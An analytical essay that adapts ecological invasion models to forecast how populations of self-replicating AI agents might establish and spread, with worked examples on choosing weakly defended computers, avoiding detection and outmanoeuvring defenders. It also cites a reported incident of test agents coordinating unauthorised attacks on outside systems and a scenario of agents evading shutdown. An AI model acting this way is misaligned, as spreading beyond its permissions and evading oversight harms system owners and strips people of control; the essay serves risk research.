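# How planning by AI agents changes forecasts of where and how fast a population takes hold

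## What invasion models assume and what a planning agent does differently

A biological invasion occurs when a species reaches a region where it did not live before, persists there and spreads. Ecologists build mathematical models to forecast how likely a newcomer is to take hold, where and how fast. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply the same kind of model to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In experiments, some of these agents have gained access to another computer and started another agent there. A group of agents that can do this is a population that could grow.

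Ecologists' invasion formulas apply more readily to a population of planning AI agents than the assumptions behind them do. Most invasion models assume that arrival is undirected and that chance decides whether each attempt to settle succeeds. These assumptions poorly describe an agent that can choose its destination, wait for a good moment and remember what went wrong last time. "Planning" here means only that a system compares the likely results of several courses of action before taking one. It doesn't imply consciousness or desire.

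### The stages of an invasion

Ecologists usually divide an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The zebra mussel, a fingernail-sized freshwater species from the rivers around the Black and Caspian Seas, went through all four in its invasion of North America. Cargo ships took on ballast water containing mussel larvae in European ports, carried it across the Atlantic (transport) and pumped it out in the Great Lakes (introduction). In 1988 biologists reported the mussel in Lake St Clair, between Michigan and Ontario, where it was already breeding (establishment). By 1990 it lived in all five Great Lakes, and it soon reached the Mississippi, both as drifting larvae and on the hulls of barges (spread).

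A species can fail at any stage, and most do. Establishment occurs when a newly arrived population can persist without further arrivals. Mussels in a harbour are not yet established if they would die out once ships stopped bringing more. Spread is the growth of an established population into new places. Propagule pressure, which combines the number of introductions with the number of individuals in each, drives the early stages. Twenty ships that release fifty larvae each bring the same total as one ship that releases a thousand, but the outcomes can differ a lot because one cold night may kill an entire large batch, while a batch of fifty may be too sparse for the survivors to find mates.

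A site is a place where a population could settle. For an animal, this is a patch of habitat, and for an AI agent, it is a computer or an account.

### Four simplifications, and what animals do to them

Four assumptions of the standard models matter once the arrivals can plan.

- Arrival does not depend on suitability. The ship empties its tanks where the cargo schedule requires, whether or not the water suits mussels.
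- Attempts are independent. When one batch of larvae dies, the odds for the next batch stay as they were.
- Timing is random. Introductions come at some average rate, with no tendency to come when a site is at its weakest.
- The rules of movement never change. The modeller estimates one rate of departure and one dispersal kernel (the probability distribution of the distances that dispersers travel) and uses them throughout.

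A population that fits these assumptions moves by blind dispersal, meaning that where and when it moves does not depend on information about where or when it is likely to succeed.

Many animals do not move as these models assume. *Anywhere but here* (Erm, Hall and Phillips, 2019) points out that most spatial models have individuals leave at fixed rates regardless of their surroundings. According to the paper, modellers do this for simplicity, despite considerable evidence that real dispersers respond to crowding, hunger and many other factors. Ecologists use the term "informed dispersal" for movement guided by such information. Some birds also inspect possible sites before settling in one, which is called prospecting.

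Erm and colleagues tested how far the information reaches in a water flea, *Daphnia carinata*. They joined pairs of containers by a tunnel about twelve centimetres long, put ten adult females in one container of each pair and let the population grow for nine days with the tunnel blocked. Then they opened the tunnel. Half of the populations stopped receiving food at home and, independently, half had food in the other container. After four days, about 26 per cent of the animals in the unfed populations had moved, against about 2 per cent in the fed ones. Food in the other container made no detectable difference. The experiment used twenty pairs of containers and a single clone, so the results are weak evidence about other animals. It also doesn't show whether the fleas ignored conditions in the other container or couldn't sense them.

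Information changed whether the animals left but had no visible effect on where they ended up. Erm and colleagues observe that invaders like these would scatter indiscriminately, and their success would depend on how much of the landscape was habitable. Invaders that could assess distant patches might advance faster, but they might also do worse if they favoured ecological traps, which are places that attract settlers even though they survive or reproduce poorly there.

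"Informed" dispersal therefore includes rules as simple as leaving when hungry. Strategic dispersal is narrower. It means choosing where to go, when, and in what group size by predicting the results of the alternatives. The boundary is not sharp, since a bird that inspects several nest sites comes close to dispersing strategically, but the water fleas' dispersal is clearly not strategic.

### What counts as one more AI agent

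Measuring a population of AI agents requires deciding what to count. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives definitions worth adopting. It defines a population as a set of active AI systems, and a unit as one member of that set that can help to add further systems. Machines, processes and requests to a model are not units. A controller with a dozen subagents is one unit if they all act as one system.

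Copying a model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces, therefore doesn't increase the population by itself. The copies are loosely like the resting eggs of water fleas, which waterfowl carry from pond to pond. But an egg may hatch unaided, while weights need someone or something to run them, with tools, memory and a budget for computing power. A population can also grow without any copying, by recruiting an AI system that is already running. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessments to follow the same logic and examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model's own capabilities.

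Starting one new unit also falls far short of establishing a population. Units disappear when their budget runs out, when they lose access to a machine, or when somebody detects them and shuts them down. Crawley and Tanaka stress that a population grows only when additions outpace these losses. An experiment in which an agent starts one working copy therefore provides evidence about introduction, but much less evidence about whether the copies would persist.

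### Why researchers discuss such populations

In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in California, was testing language-model agents on autonomous tasks with this risk in mind. The team later became METR, and in 2024 it described "rogue replication", a scenario in which agents outside anyone's control obtain money and computing power, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. That scenario is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the replication experiments of 2025 and 2026.

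More recently, in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw on evolutionary biology to ask under what conditions AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. They take decades of experiments with simple self-copying programs to suggest that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception.

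Press coverage turned this into a comparison with invasive species, as in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. The phrase comes from the headline, while the article discusses bacteria and pests. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, does the same. Its central warning is that any imperfect control of reproduction will select for whatever traits allow escape from it. This warning concerns a population under attack, as when antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, whereas invasion models predict whether newcomers take hold in the first place. The two are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and resistance can evolve without planning, as it does in bacteria.

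### Being able to spread and being inclined to

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that greater ability does not bring a drive to escape. Chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. He argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Today's AI systems, by contrast, have been domesticated, since companies and customers favour the obedient ones. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already replicated in experiments without being explicitly prompted to. They concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but argue that it still makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

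Boudry seems right that ability and inclination are separate, but his list of where inclination can come from looks too short. An agent may spread because spreading helps with a task a person gave it. Crawley and Tanaka point to an incident in July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had bred those agents for dominance, but Crawley and Tanaka read the incident as a case of agents collectively pursuing harmful intermediate goals to obtain rewards. A person can also supply the inclination directly by telling agents to spread, and Boudry himself finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-reproducing systems, by accident or on purpose.

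An agent's inclination to copy itself determines how many attempts it makes, and its capability determines what share of them succeed. A test in which experimenters instruct an agent to copy itself measures only that share. If a forecaster multiplies the share by an assumed large number of attempts, the number of attempts is still a guess.

### Foresight, target selection, timing and learning

Evolution and planning can both make a population better at spreading, but at very different speeds. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the two in a mathematical model. Each individual picks one of two actions, and the state of the environment determines which one leads to offspring. Lo and Zhao ask how many generations a population needs to recover its lost growth after the environment changes.

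Under natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long, because the population has to wait for individuals who already behave suitably to multiply, and these may be very rare at the start. If individuals learn and pass on what they learn, adaptation no longer depends on those rare individuals. If learning works well enough, adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of their own behaviour, test them and keep the best. But when the test rewards the wrong thing, more search brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. These results are theorems about a simple model, not measurements of any real AI system. Ecological traps are a similar failure in animals. A planner with an inaccurate model of the world can do worse than a population that disperses at random.

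A strategic disperser has four abilities that a blind one lacks. Foresight means predicting what an option would bring before trying it. Target selection means ranking sites and going to the promising ones. Timing means delaying an attempt or making it earlier because of what the agent expects to find. Learning means using the result of one attempt to change a later one, whether or not the same unit makes both.

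An agent can have some of these four abilities without the others. A program that works through a fixed list of poorly defended sites selects targets without learning anything. One that repeats whatever worked last time does learn, but it has no foresight. Foresight makes the other three abilities more dangerous because an agent that has it can avoid a failure that no member of its population has yet suffered.

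Learning in particular is easy to overrate. An AI system that discovers how to escape control can pass the method on only if it can communicate with other systems and they can tell a good lesson from a bad one. TechRadar's claim that every other system could learn the method immediately assumes both. Crawley and Tanaka, whose model lets units pool their discoveries, warn that communication or evaluation can become a bottleneck.

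### How much of a model has to change

To account for planning, a forecast may need new numbers in an old formula, a different formula, or a model that includes the defender. To see how much these options differ, suppose fifty units each try to settle at one site, each with a one-in-fifty chance of success, so that on average one succeeds.

In the mildest case, planning changes only the value of a parameter. If the units can recognise weak sites, their chance of success might rise to one in ten, and the average to five. The same formula still applies, but the forecaster needs a better estimate of that chance, and old data from arrivals that could not recognise such sites will not provide it.

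A deeper change is that events come to depend on one another in new ways. Suppose the chance of success is again one in fifty, but all fifty sites run the same software, so a single flaw decides every attempt. The average is still one success. Independent attempts would all fail in about 36 per cent of cases, but with the shared flaw they all fail in 98 per cent and all succeed in the other 2 per cent. Adjusting the one-in-fifty figure can't make a model with independent attempts produce this forecast. Learning also creates dependence, since a failure today changes the odds tomorrow, and so does collaboration. In the collaborative version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, an attempt is more likely to succeed when more units join in.

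Behaviour that responds to the defender is the hardest change to handle. If the defender in the example completely secures half of the sites, blind arrivals keep turning up at those sites, and settlements fall by half. Units that can see which sites are secure go to the others, and if enough of those remain, settlements may not fall at all. A forecaster who had measured the benefit on blind invaders would greatly overestimate the protection against these units. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. People adjust to a new policy, so patterns recorded under the old one stop holding. Adjustment can also help the defender, because units with predictable preferences will go to a decoy that random arrivals would mostly miss.

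Crawley and Tanaka do not go this far. They assume that a constant fraction of units disappears in each interval, whatever the size of the population, and they suggest as an extension that larger populations might attract more detection. Even with that extension, both the defender and the agents would follow fixed rules. The closest real record of two sides adjusting to each other is probably the decades-long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which Boudry cites. Neither side has won for good, and Boudry finds this reassuring. But people wrote both the viruses and the defences, at roughly the same pace, so we cannot infer from that record how the contest would go if the invading programs did the planning themselves.

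## Set the baseline for attempts that are independent of one another

To judge what planning changes, a forecaster first needs the chance of establishment for arrivals that don't plan. That chance is usually low. According to the US National Academies' *Establishment*, a review of how immigrant plants, insects and pathogens persist, about 10 per cent of insect species introduced to a new range become established. Even among insects that people select and release to control pests, about two in three fail to establish.

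Bad luck alone can explain some of these failures. The standard way to calculate how many requires only a birth rate and a death rate.

### The chance that a few founders take hold

Suppose each member of a population reproduces at rate b and dies at rate d, independently of the others. This is a birth-death process. If b is larger than d, the population grows on average, but a lone founder's line may still die out eventually. Let x be the chance that it does.

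The next event in the founder's life is either its death, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). A death ends the line. A birth leaves two individuals, each of which starts a line of its own, and both lines then have to die out, which has probability x². So:

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × x²

Multiplying by b + d and rearranging gives (x − 1)(bx − d) = 0, so x is either 1 or d/b. When b is larger than d, the right answer is d/b. This is because the chance of having died out by a given date starts at zero, climbs over time and levels off at the smaller solution. When b is no larger than d, extinction is certain. With n founders, all n lines must die out, so:

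chance of establishment = 1 − (d/b)^n

Suppose b = 1 and d = 0.8. A single founder then has a 20 per cent chance of establishing a population, compared with 67 per cent for a group of five and about 89 per cent for a group of ten. Most of the extinction risk comes early. A lone founder has a 44 per cent chance of dying before it reproduces, but a population that has reached twenty has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever dying out.

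The rates b and d affect the chance of establishment only through their ratio. If births and deaths both happened a hundred times faster, the chance of establishment would stay the same, but the outcome would be clear a hundred times sooner. Software can copy itself far faster than any animal breeds, but this makes establishment more likely only if births speed up more than deaths do.

### The chance that one of many introductions succeeds

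Now let p be the chance that a single introduction succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent introductions all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 per cent, it takes 69 introductions to reach an even chance of at least one success and about 300 to reach 95 per cent. A forecast must also state a period, because k rises as long as introductions continue. The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a study of ballast water, points out that any introduction with a non-zero chance of success will eventually succeed if people repeat it for ever.

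The two formulas are equivalent. If each of k introductions brings n founders, they all fail with probability (d/b)^(nk), so the probability depends only on the total number of founders. Ten birds have an 89 per cent chance of leaving a population somewhere, whether they are released together or one by one at ten separate places.

In real populations, as with the mussel larvae, how the founders are divided into groups also matters, since they may need one another to find mates and bad weather can kill a whole group at once. The review *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* links larger groups mainly to protection against the chance deaths of individuals, and more introductions mainly to protection against bad conditions. Computer simulations by the ecologist Fritzi Grevstad, described in the National Academies review, are consistent with this. A single large introduction was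 most likely to succeed when founders needed one another and conditions were steady, but many small introductions did better when conditions varied a lot.

### Letting success depend on arriving together

Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, allowed for founders that need one another by adding one parameter to the baseline. Let p now be the chance that a single founder establishes a population, and write α for −ln(1 − p). The chance for N founders, 1 − (1 − p)^N, then becomes 1 − e^(−αN). Leung and colleagues raise N to a power c:

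chance of establishment = 1 − e^(−αN^c)

When c equals 1, this is the baseline again. When c is greater than 1, small groups do worse than expected from their numbers alone, and the curve of success against group size becomes S-shaped.

Suppose that c is 2 and that ten founders arriving together still have an 89 per cent chance of success. A lone founder's chance is then about 2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the baseline. If the ten arrive separately, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 89 to 20 per cent. Two models can therefore give the same forecast for ten founders arriving together but very different forecasts for ten arriving separately. The formula still has no critical population size, below which a population tends to shrink, because smaller groups just have a lower chance of success.

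Leung and colleagues tested the model on zebra mussels, using records from 1992 to 1996 that showed which of 1,589 inland lakes in Michigan had mussels. They had no count of the mussels reaching each lake, so they estimated arrivals from boat traffic using a gravity model, in which closer and more attractive lakes draw more boats. They then compared their forecasts with the invasions of 1997 to 2001, which they had not used to fit the model.

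The model correctly predicted up to nine times as many invasions as random guessing. With c included, the average predicted probability was four times as high for lakes that were later invaded as for lakes that stayed clear, compared with only twice as high without c. These results are better evidence than a close fit to old data would be, but the arrivals were estimated, and busy lakes may also suit mussels better than quiet ones for other reasons.

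### What the records of releases show

Estimating p requires a record of failures, because every species would appear to have succeeded if we counted only the survivors. Most invasions leave no such record. Nobody notices the larvae that die in a harbour, for example. Birds are the main exception. In the nineteenth century, settlers in New Zealand formed acclimatisation societies, clubs that imported foreign birds and mammals, and historians can still trace many of their releases, including those that failed. Ecologists have since assembled similar records from around the world.

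Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled the evidence on founder numbers for birds and many other organisms. They searched about 3,000 papers and kept 56 studies, with 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment. The average effect was 0.47 on a scale close to that of a correlation coefficient, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.34 to 0.59. Effects were smaller in studies of plants than in studies of animals, and smaller in analyses that took other explanations into account. Bird introductions to New Zealand gave a higher figure, 0.74, but its interval overlapped the interval for the overall average. This overlap suggests that the general result isn't peculiar to New Zealand, as some critics had suspected it was.

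Forecasters also need to know how steeply success rises with founder number, which a correlation doesn't show. Cassey and colleagues estimated this by combining raw data from eleven experiments in which researchers set the number of founders. Each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11, with an interval of 7 to 18.5. Most of the rise in success came between 10 and 100 founders.

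The experiments are roughly consistent with independence, since a tenfold increase in founders always multiplies the odds by at least ten in the baseline formula. But they don't confirm it, because founders that need one another make the curve steeper, differences between sites make it flatter, and the two effects could cancel out. Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn (2014), in *A population model for predicting the successful establishment of introduced bird species*, treat the relative importance of the processes behind the founder-number effect as an open question.

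Success rises much less steeply with the number of founders in the worldwide bird records than in the experiments. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* re-analyses 832 introductions. In the smallest size class, 64 of 227 introductions succeeded, or 28 per cent. Across all 832, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.4. Allowing for the type of bird and the place of release raised that figure to about 2.6, still far below ten.

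### Did people release more of the birds that were already succeeding?

That re-analysis was a reply to the ecologists Michael Moulton and Wendell Cropper, who had argued in 2019 that the same records show no effect of founder number. The statistical part of their case looks weak. One of their tests used only groups of two to ten birds, a range too narrow to reveal much. Another sorted the introductions into 38 size classes, and the re-analysis found a clear effect in those classes after weighting each by the number of introductions it contained.

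Their more interesting objection is that the records often add up all the birds of one species that people released in one area, even if the releases were years apart. Imagine a society that releases twenty birds of each of two species. One species breeds and the other vanishes, so the society releases eighty more of the first. The records now show a success with a hundred founders and a failure with twenty, although both species started with twenty. Enough cases like this would make founder number appear to affect success even if it didn't.

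The re-analysis offers three replies. Earlier historical work found that success did not consistently lead to more releases. Founder number also predicts success among birds that people released only once, where this bias can't arise. The effect also appears in experiments, where researchers set founder numbers in advance. The last two replies seem strong enough to show that the effect is real, but they don't establish its exact size in the pooled bird records. The bias could even make the effect look smaller than it is, if societies released more birds into populations that were failing. The re-analysis and much of the work it defends came from the same researchers, so an independent check of the historical claim would be welcome.

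The dispute matters to forecasters because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. If a society releases more birds wherever the first ones thrived, its attempts are not independent, and the total number of founders is partly a result of success.

### Poor sites flatten the curve

The curve in the bird records is most likely flat because many birds went to places where no number of founders would have been enough. In *Quantifying invasion risk*, Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014) derived equations that include differences between sites as well as chance deaths and founders' need for one another. Differences between sites disproportionately lower the success of large groups, which is the opposite of the effect of founders' need for one another. Duncan and colleagues conclude that unfavourable environments are often the major cause of failure.

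Suppose that founders always fail at half of all sites and that a lone founder has a 20 per cent chance of success at the rest. Averaged over all sites, the chance that at least one founder succeeds is 10 per cent with one founder, 45 per cent with ten and 50 per cent with a hundred. A forecaster who knew only the 10 per cent figure and applied the baseline formula would predict 65 per cent for ten founders and near certainty for a hundred.

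A field experiment shows a similar pattern. Jane Memmott and colleagues made 55 releases of a small sap-sucking insect that feeds on broom, an invasive shrub in New Zealand. They planned groups of 2, 4, 10, 30, 90 and 270, though some turned out slightly smaller. Several years later, populations survived from 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the releases, from the smallest group size to the largest. If the founders had been independent and the sites alike, the 20 per cent success of the pairs would imply more than 60 per cent for groups of ten and more than 90 per cent for groups of thirty. The individual percentages are rough, because there were only ten releases of most sizes and five of the largest, but overall, survival rose with group size much more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

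Larger analyses also find that places matter. The re-analysis of the bird records cites a global study in which the characteristics of the location together explained the most variation in success, while founder number was the best single predictor. Duncan's *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* applies the same idea to dung beetles introduced to Australia.

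Putting the average value of p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the right answer if each attempt goes to a new site drawn at random. If all k attempts go to the same site, the average gives too high an answer, because repeated attempts don't help at a hopeless site. With the invented numbers above, ten lone founders have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success if they go to ten random sites, and 45 per cent if they all go to one random site.

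### Carrying the formula over to AI units

Each quantity in the baseline has a counterpart in a population of AI agents.

| Quantity | Introduced birds | AI units |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | A bird that arrives alive | A unit that is running at a new site and can help to add more |
| Attempt | One release in one place | One try at settling a site, from its start until it succeeds or ends |
| Birth | A chick that survives to breed | A unit that an existing unit adds |
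| Loss | A death | A unit that stops for good, for lack of money or access or because somebody shuts it down |

The model by Crawley and Tanaka has a version without collaboration that fits this scheme well. In each interval, every unit makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of the existing units disappears. So κq plays the part of the birth rate b, and μ plays the part of the death rate d. Crawley and Tanaka follow the average population, which grows whenever q exceeds μ/κ. The birth-death calculation adds something that an average conceals, namely that a population with favourable odds can still vanish by chance while it is small. If each success adds exactly one unit, n founders establish a population with probability:

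1 − (μ/κq)^n

Suppose 10 per cent of attempts succeed, each success adds one unit, and 8 per cent of units disappear per interval. The ratio of the loss rate to the success rate is 0.8, so a lone unit again has a 20 per cent chance of taking hold, and ten units have an 89 per cent chance.

Software may not grow one unit at a time, because a single success might give a unit room to start ten others. Suppose successes are ten times rarer, at 1 per cent, but each adds ten units. The average growth rate is the same as before, but repeating the derivation with batches of ten gives a lone founder only about a 4 per cent chance of establishment. Most such founders disappear before their first success, and the few that succeed grow quickly. A forecaster who knows only the average growth rate would miss this fivefold difference.

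A count of founders should include only offspring that can themselves reproduce, which is how Hintze (2026) counts them in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. He built a very small language model, with about 1.2 million parameters, that reproduces by writing out a program which trains its successor. In each of three generations he drew twenty offspring from one parent. Of the sixty, 43 were exact copies, and the other 17 contained errors that left them unable to reproduce. Counting every offspring as a founder would have overstated the number by about 40 per cent. That percentage is a poor guide to large agents, which could copy their files without error, but their copies can fail for other reasons, such as a missing tool or an empty account. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, likewise requires a working copy, and it scores separately how well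 replication persists.

It is harder to decide what counts as one attempt. A program could try the same thing at the same site a thousand times in an hour. If the first try fails for a reason that doesn't change, the rest will fail too, and entering k = 1,000 in the formula would be badly wrong. A reasonable rule is to count tries that are bound to succeed or fail together as one attempt. The formula also requires p to stay the same across attempts, which it won't if agents learn from their failures.

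Outside the laboratory, nobody seems to have measured any of the rates this calculation needs. Replication tests can estimate q under the conditions the experimenters set, and some can show how many units a success adds. It is unknown how many attempts agents would make on their own, or at what share of real sites they could settle.

The loss rate μ is probably the largest gap. Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. If he is right, losses would be high, but this is his judgement, not a measured rate. *OpenLife (2026)* comes a little closer to a measurement, with language-model agents that ran for months in an open deployment while their budgets fell. None of them earned money unaided until day 85, when a stranger paid five dollars for a book of one agent's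 essays. This suggests that paying for computing power may be a serious obstacle, but we can't estimate a general loss rate from a few agents in one project.

A forecaster also can't use the critical range of 10 to 100 founders from animals. Many animals need mates, and the National Academies review notes that, in theory, species that reproduce without sex can persist from smaller populations. An AI unit that can add others by itself resembles those species, so a single founder might be enough. That depends heavily on the missing loss rate, the share of units that disappear in each interval. Suppose a laboratory had correctly measured a 10 per cent success rate, with one unit added per success. If the loss rate were 2 per cent, a lone founder would have an 80 per cent chance of establishing a population. If it were 10 per cent or more, the founder would have no chance.

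## Replace random arrival with chosen targets

The baseline's average chance of success applies only to arrivals that land at random sites. A unit that inspects several sites before trying one should succeed more often than that average. The size of its advantage depends mainly on how rare good sites are and how much effort inspection takes.

### What it is worth to look first

Suppose that 5 per cent of sites are weak, meaning that an attempt there succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and that attempts at all other sites succeed 1 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.) A blind arrival then succeeds with probability:

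0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295, or about 3 per cent

Now let a unit inspect n random sites, without error, and try the best one. With probability 0.95^n none of them is weak, so:

chance of success = 0.40 × (1 − 0.95^n) + 0.01 × 0.95^n

With twenty inspections, the unit has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one weak site and a 26 per cent chance of success. Further inspections raise the chance of success towards a limit of 40 per cent, the rate at the best kind of site.

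The baseline formula also gives ten blind arrivals at ten random sites a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. In this example, looking at twenty sites raises the chance of success about as much as making ten attempts instead of one. A forecaster who multiplies the number of attempts by the average rate would miss all of that gain.

Inspecting a site usually carries some risk, because somebody may notice the unit and shut it down. If each inspection has a 3 per cent chance of ending the attempt, the unit survives n inspections with probability 0.97^n, and the formula above has to be multiplied by that factor.

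| Sites inspected | Success if inspection is safe | Success with a 3% risk per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 19 | 25% | 14% |
| 40 | 35% | 10% |

The best number is 19, which gives a 14 per cent chance of success. But fixing the number in advance is a wasteful way to search. A unit that finds a weak site on its third inspection would go on to run the risk sixteen more times for nothing. Suppose instead that it stops at the first weak site it finds, and call its chance of success V. Each inspection leaves it running with probability 0.97. It then either finds a weak site or is back where it started:

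V = 0.97 × (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × V)

This gives V = 0.25. The unit makes about 13 inspections on average, fewer than under the fixed plan, and succeeds far more often. A forecast for a planner therefore needs assumptions about both how and how much the planner searches.

Most ecological models use the fixed plan, which biologists call "best of n". Ponchon, Scarpa and colleagues (2021), in *Prospecting and informed dispersal*, cite mate-choice studies in which searching one option at a time did better, especially when searching was costly. They add that nobody had yet tested whether this holds for dispersal.

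### Inspections that can be wrong

So far the unit has recognised a weak site whenever it saw one. Suppose instead that an inspection flags 80 per cent of weak sites as promising, but also flags 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 sites, 50 are weak and 950 are not. The unit would flag 40 of the weak ones and 95 of the rest, so only 40 of the 135 promising sites, or 30 per cent, are really weak. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads:

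P(weak | promising) = P(weak) × P(promising | weak) / P(promising)

An attempt at a promising site succeeds with probability 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 13 per cent. That is still four times the blind rate, but if the unit inspects each site only once, it cannot exceed 13 per cent, however many sites it inspects safely. When each inspection again carries a 3 per cent risk, a unit that tries the first promising site it finds succeeds 10 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when its inspections were perfect.

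A unit could inspect every promising site a second time. If the errors of the two inspections are independent, a site that passes both gives a 31 per cent chance of success, and the unit succeeds 17 per cent of the time overall, despite the extra risk of the second inspection. But the errors may well not be independent, because a decoy built to look weak will probably pass the second inspection as easily as the first. Decoys also make the first inspection less informative. If they raise the share of sites that aren't weak but are flagged as promising from 10 to 30 per cent of all such sites, the chance of success at a promising site drops from 13 to 6 per cent.

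When the signal of a patch's quality is poor enough, an animal can do better by moving without inspecting any patches first. Ponchon and colleagues found this in a simulation of birds that nest in colonies. The birds lived in 25 patches whose quality drifted from year to year, and each bird inherited from its mother the number of patches it would inspect before moving. The simulation ran for 20,000 years, long enough for natural selection to settle on a number.

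The outcome depended on how sharply the birds could tell patches apart. Under the loosest rule, a bird chose among the patches it had inspected in proportion to the breeding success it saw there, so it would choose a patch with 50 per cent success over one with 40 per cent only 56 times in 100. Under a sharper rule, it would choose the better patch 99 times in 100. When the birds chose loosely and each inspection carried a 1 per cent risk of death, selection tended to favour random dispersal among birds that already used information to decide when to leave. When they chose sharply, selection favoured inspecting patches, but fewer than five, whether or not inspection carried a risk.

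A forecaster could borrow this device, since real agents will presumably fall somewhere between random arrival and perfect choice. One extra parameter, the sharpness of the choice rule, covers that whole range. Estimating it would require data on the sites agents inspected and rejected, as well as those they tried.

### How animals look before they settle

Audouin's gull, a seabird that nests on Mediterranean beaches and marshes, is a good example of inspection in the wild. Between 2010 and 2012, Oro, Bécares and colleagues fitted 84 gulls in Spain's Ebro Delta with GPS loggers and got usable tracks from 46 (*High frequency of prospecting for informed dispersal and colonisation*, 2021). Although the birds were incubating eggs, 59 per cent of those tracked stopped for more than ten minutes at another site where gulls bred or would later breed. Half of these visitors went only to occupied colonies,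 a quarter went only to empty sites that gulls colonised within five years, and a quarter went to both.

Satellite transmitters on an earlier group of gulls tracked 14 birds for at least two breeding seasons. Failed breeders made more visits, and to more places, than successful breeders. One failed breeder made three trips to a site 360 kilometres away in northern Africa and moved there the following season.

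In the GPS data, more gulls visited colonies that were nearer and larger. Large colonies of this species have historically bred more successfully, so the number of birds already present is a quick and usable sign of a site's quality. Empty sites lack this sign. Some of the satellite-tracked birds inspected empty sites for at least three seasons in a row, but none of them colonised one.

These samples are small, and Oro and colleagues had to assume that gulls stopping on the coast were inspecting it rather than resting. The only empty sites on their list were ones that gulls later colonised, so we can't tell how often gulls inspect a site and reject it. We would need that rate to turn an observed visit into a probability of settlement.

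Simulations help explain why animals typically inspect only a few sites. Rohwäder and Jeltsch (2026), in *How Prospecting for Informed Dispersal Shapes Biodiversity Patterns in a Metacommunity*, modelled ten species of small mammal in 25 identical patches. Populations died out at random, and animals that left home inspected some number of other patches and moved to the best. Any amount of inspection made emptied patches refill faster. But when every animal inspected all 24 alternatives, they tended to pick the same one. Recently emptied patches became a kind of ecological trap, because so many newcomers arrived that food ran short.

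Rohwäder and Jeltsch also added a 1 or 2 per cent risk of death for each patch inspected. Fully informed animals then had the lowest chance of settling anywhere, and animals that moved at random had the highest. When offspring inherited their mother's inspection effort, with some variation, the average effort stabilised at between two and seven patches.

Two to seven is far below the 19 in the worked example, but I don't think the figures conflict. Weak sites are rare in the worked example, so the unit has to look at many sites to find one. If half of all sites were weak instead of 5 per cent, the best fixed number would fall from 19 to five. The animals also compete. If they all choose the site that looks best, it stops being the best once they arrive, so knowing which site it is becomes less valuable.

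Competition of this kind may limit AI units too. Suppose there are a hundred sites, five of them weak, and fifty units. If the units arrive at random, they will average about 1.5 successes in total. If they all go to weak sites and there is unlimited room, they will average 20. But if each site can be settled only once, perhaps because its computing power is limited, they can settle the five weak sites and very little else. A lone unit therefore gets the full gain from choosing well, but a forecaster who multiplied that gain by the size of a large population would overestimate the number of settlements. We would need evidence to know whether computers fill up in this way, and the answer probably differs a lot between a laptop and a data centre.

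### Where the agent expects to gain

When arrivals are random, the risk at a site is the number of arrivals multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Leung and colleagues used this calculation to forecast mussel invasions from boat traffic.

A planning agent breaks the link between traffic and risk. It compares sites by something like:

expected gain = chance of success × value of the site to the agent − cost of trying

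Suppose 90 of every 100 random arrivals reach a busy site, where 1 per cent of them settle, and the other ten reach a quiet site, where 5 per cent settle. On average, 0.9 will settle at the busy site and 0.5 at the quiet one. If the same hundred can choose and value both sites equally, they will all go to the quiet site, where an average of five will settle. The risk at the busy site falls to zero, though the site itself has not changed. Now suppose the busy site is worth ten times as much to them. Ignoring the effort of trying, the expected gain per attempt is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 at the busy site and 0.05 at the quiet one, so all hundred go to the busy site.

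To map the risk, a forecaster therefore has to know what the agents are seeking. Animals usually seek food, shelter or mates, and the same places tend to be valuable to every member of a species. But the places an AI agent values can depend on whatever task it is doing.

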